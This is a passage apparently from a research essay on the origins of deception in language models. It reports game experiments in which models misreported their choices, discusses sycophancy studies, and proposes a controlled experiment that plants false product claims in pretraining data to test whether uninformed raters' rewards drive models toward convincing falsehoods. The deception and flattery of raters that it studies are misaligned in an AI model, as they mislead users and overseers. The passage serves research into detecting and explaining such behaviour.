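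Each of the eight models played 144 games in each version. In the main version, they misreported their choices in 217 of 1,152 games. False reports fell to 50 when the other player chose before the model sent its message, which meant the message could not affect the result, and to 64 when every outcome was worth nothing to either player. Llama 3 70B misreported most often, with 71 false reports in the main version, 25 when the other player had already chosen and 32 when there was nothing to win.

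A fixed trick, like the opossum's, wouldn't vary like this, so the models' messages seem closer to the flexible deception that Thormann describes. But the models also misreported in 172 games of a version where both players did best by cooperating and had much less to gain from lying, so some of the false reports must have been mistakes or habits.

The drop from 217 to 50 could also come from predicting what people write. People who describe card games or negotiations usually write about bluffs made before the other person decides, because a later bluff would be pointless. A model that predicts such text well will bluff in the same places, even if training never rewarded it for a successful bluff, and a model that had earned rewards by bluffing would do much the same. Taylor and Bergen compared different released models, not one model before and after reward training, so their results don't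 favour either explanation.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied both how common a falsehood is and how many readers believe it. Researchers could do this with false claims about invented products that appear nowhere else in the training text. They would first ask a panel which claims they found believable. For each product, they would pick a convincing claim that 60 per cent of the panel believed and an unconvincing one that 10 per cent believed. For a random half of the products, the pretraining text would contain ninety pages with the unconvincing claim and ten with the convincing one. For the other half, the numbers would be reversed.

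After pretraining, the model should give each claim a probability close to the share of pages that make it, regardless of how convincing the claim is. It might still give convincing claims slightly higher probabilities because they resemble other things people write. The researchers would therefore need to record the probabilities before any further training to measure what that training changed.

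Researchers would then train four copies of the base model differently. The first would learn only from example answers. The second would be rewarded by raters who knew nothing about the products except what the model told them, and the third by raters who had seen the facts. The fourth would be rewarded with the uninformed raters' ratings, shuffled among the answers, so that it got the same amount of reward but none of it depended on what anyone believed.

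Suppose the model can give only two answers, the convincing claim with a starting probability of 0.1 and the unconvincing one with 0.9, and uninformed raters approve of whatever they believe. Under the update rule from the tablets example, the first full step raises the convincing claim's score by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.15) = 0.045 and lowers the other claim's score by the same amount. After fourteen such steps, the convincing claim becomes the more likely answer. Informed raters reject both claims equally, so neither gains on the other. With shuffled ratings, neither should gain on average.

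If the convincing claims became more common only with the uninformed raters, the raters' false beliefs would explain the increase. If they increased just as much with shuffled ratings, something else about the training would be responsible. If they didn't increase with any of the raters, reward training would influence deception much less than the theory predicts, at least for claims of this kind.

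Researchers have already done parts of this. Liang and colleagues changed what the judge knew, and Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures responses to pressure in 741 saved versions of models from 30 families, 504 of them saved during pretraining, so researchers can follow a change in much finer steps than a before-and-after comparison allows. The expensive part is pretraining a model on text that the researchers control, though a small model might be enough.

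Researchers could learn something about function from such an experiment because they would know each model's history. The models' answers alone would not reveal that history. If people had produced the same sets of ninety and ten pages by copying whichever claim fooled them, a base model trained on those pages would give the same answers.
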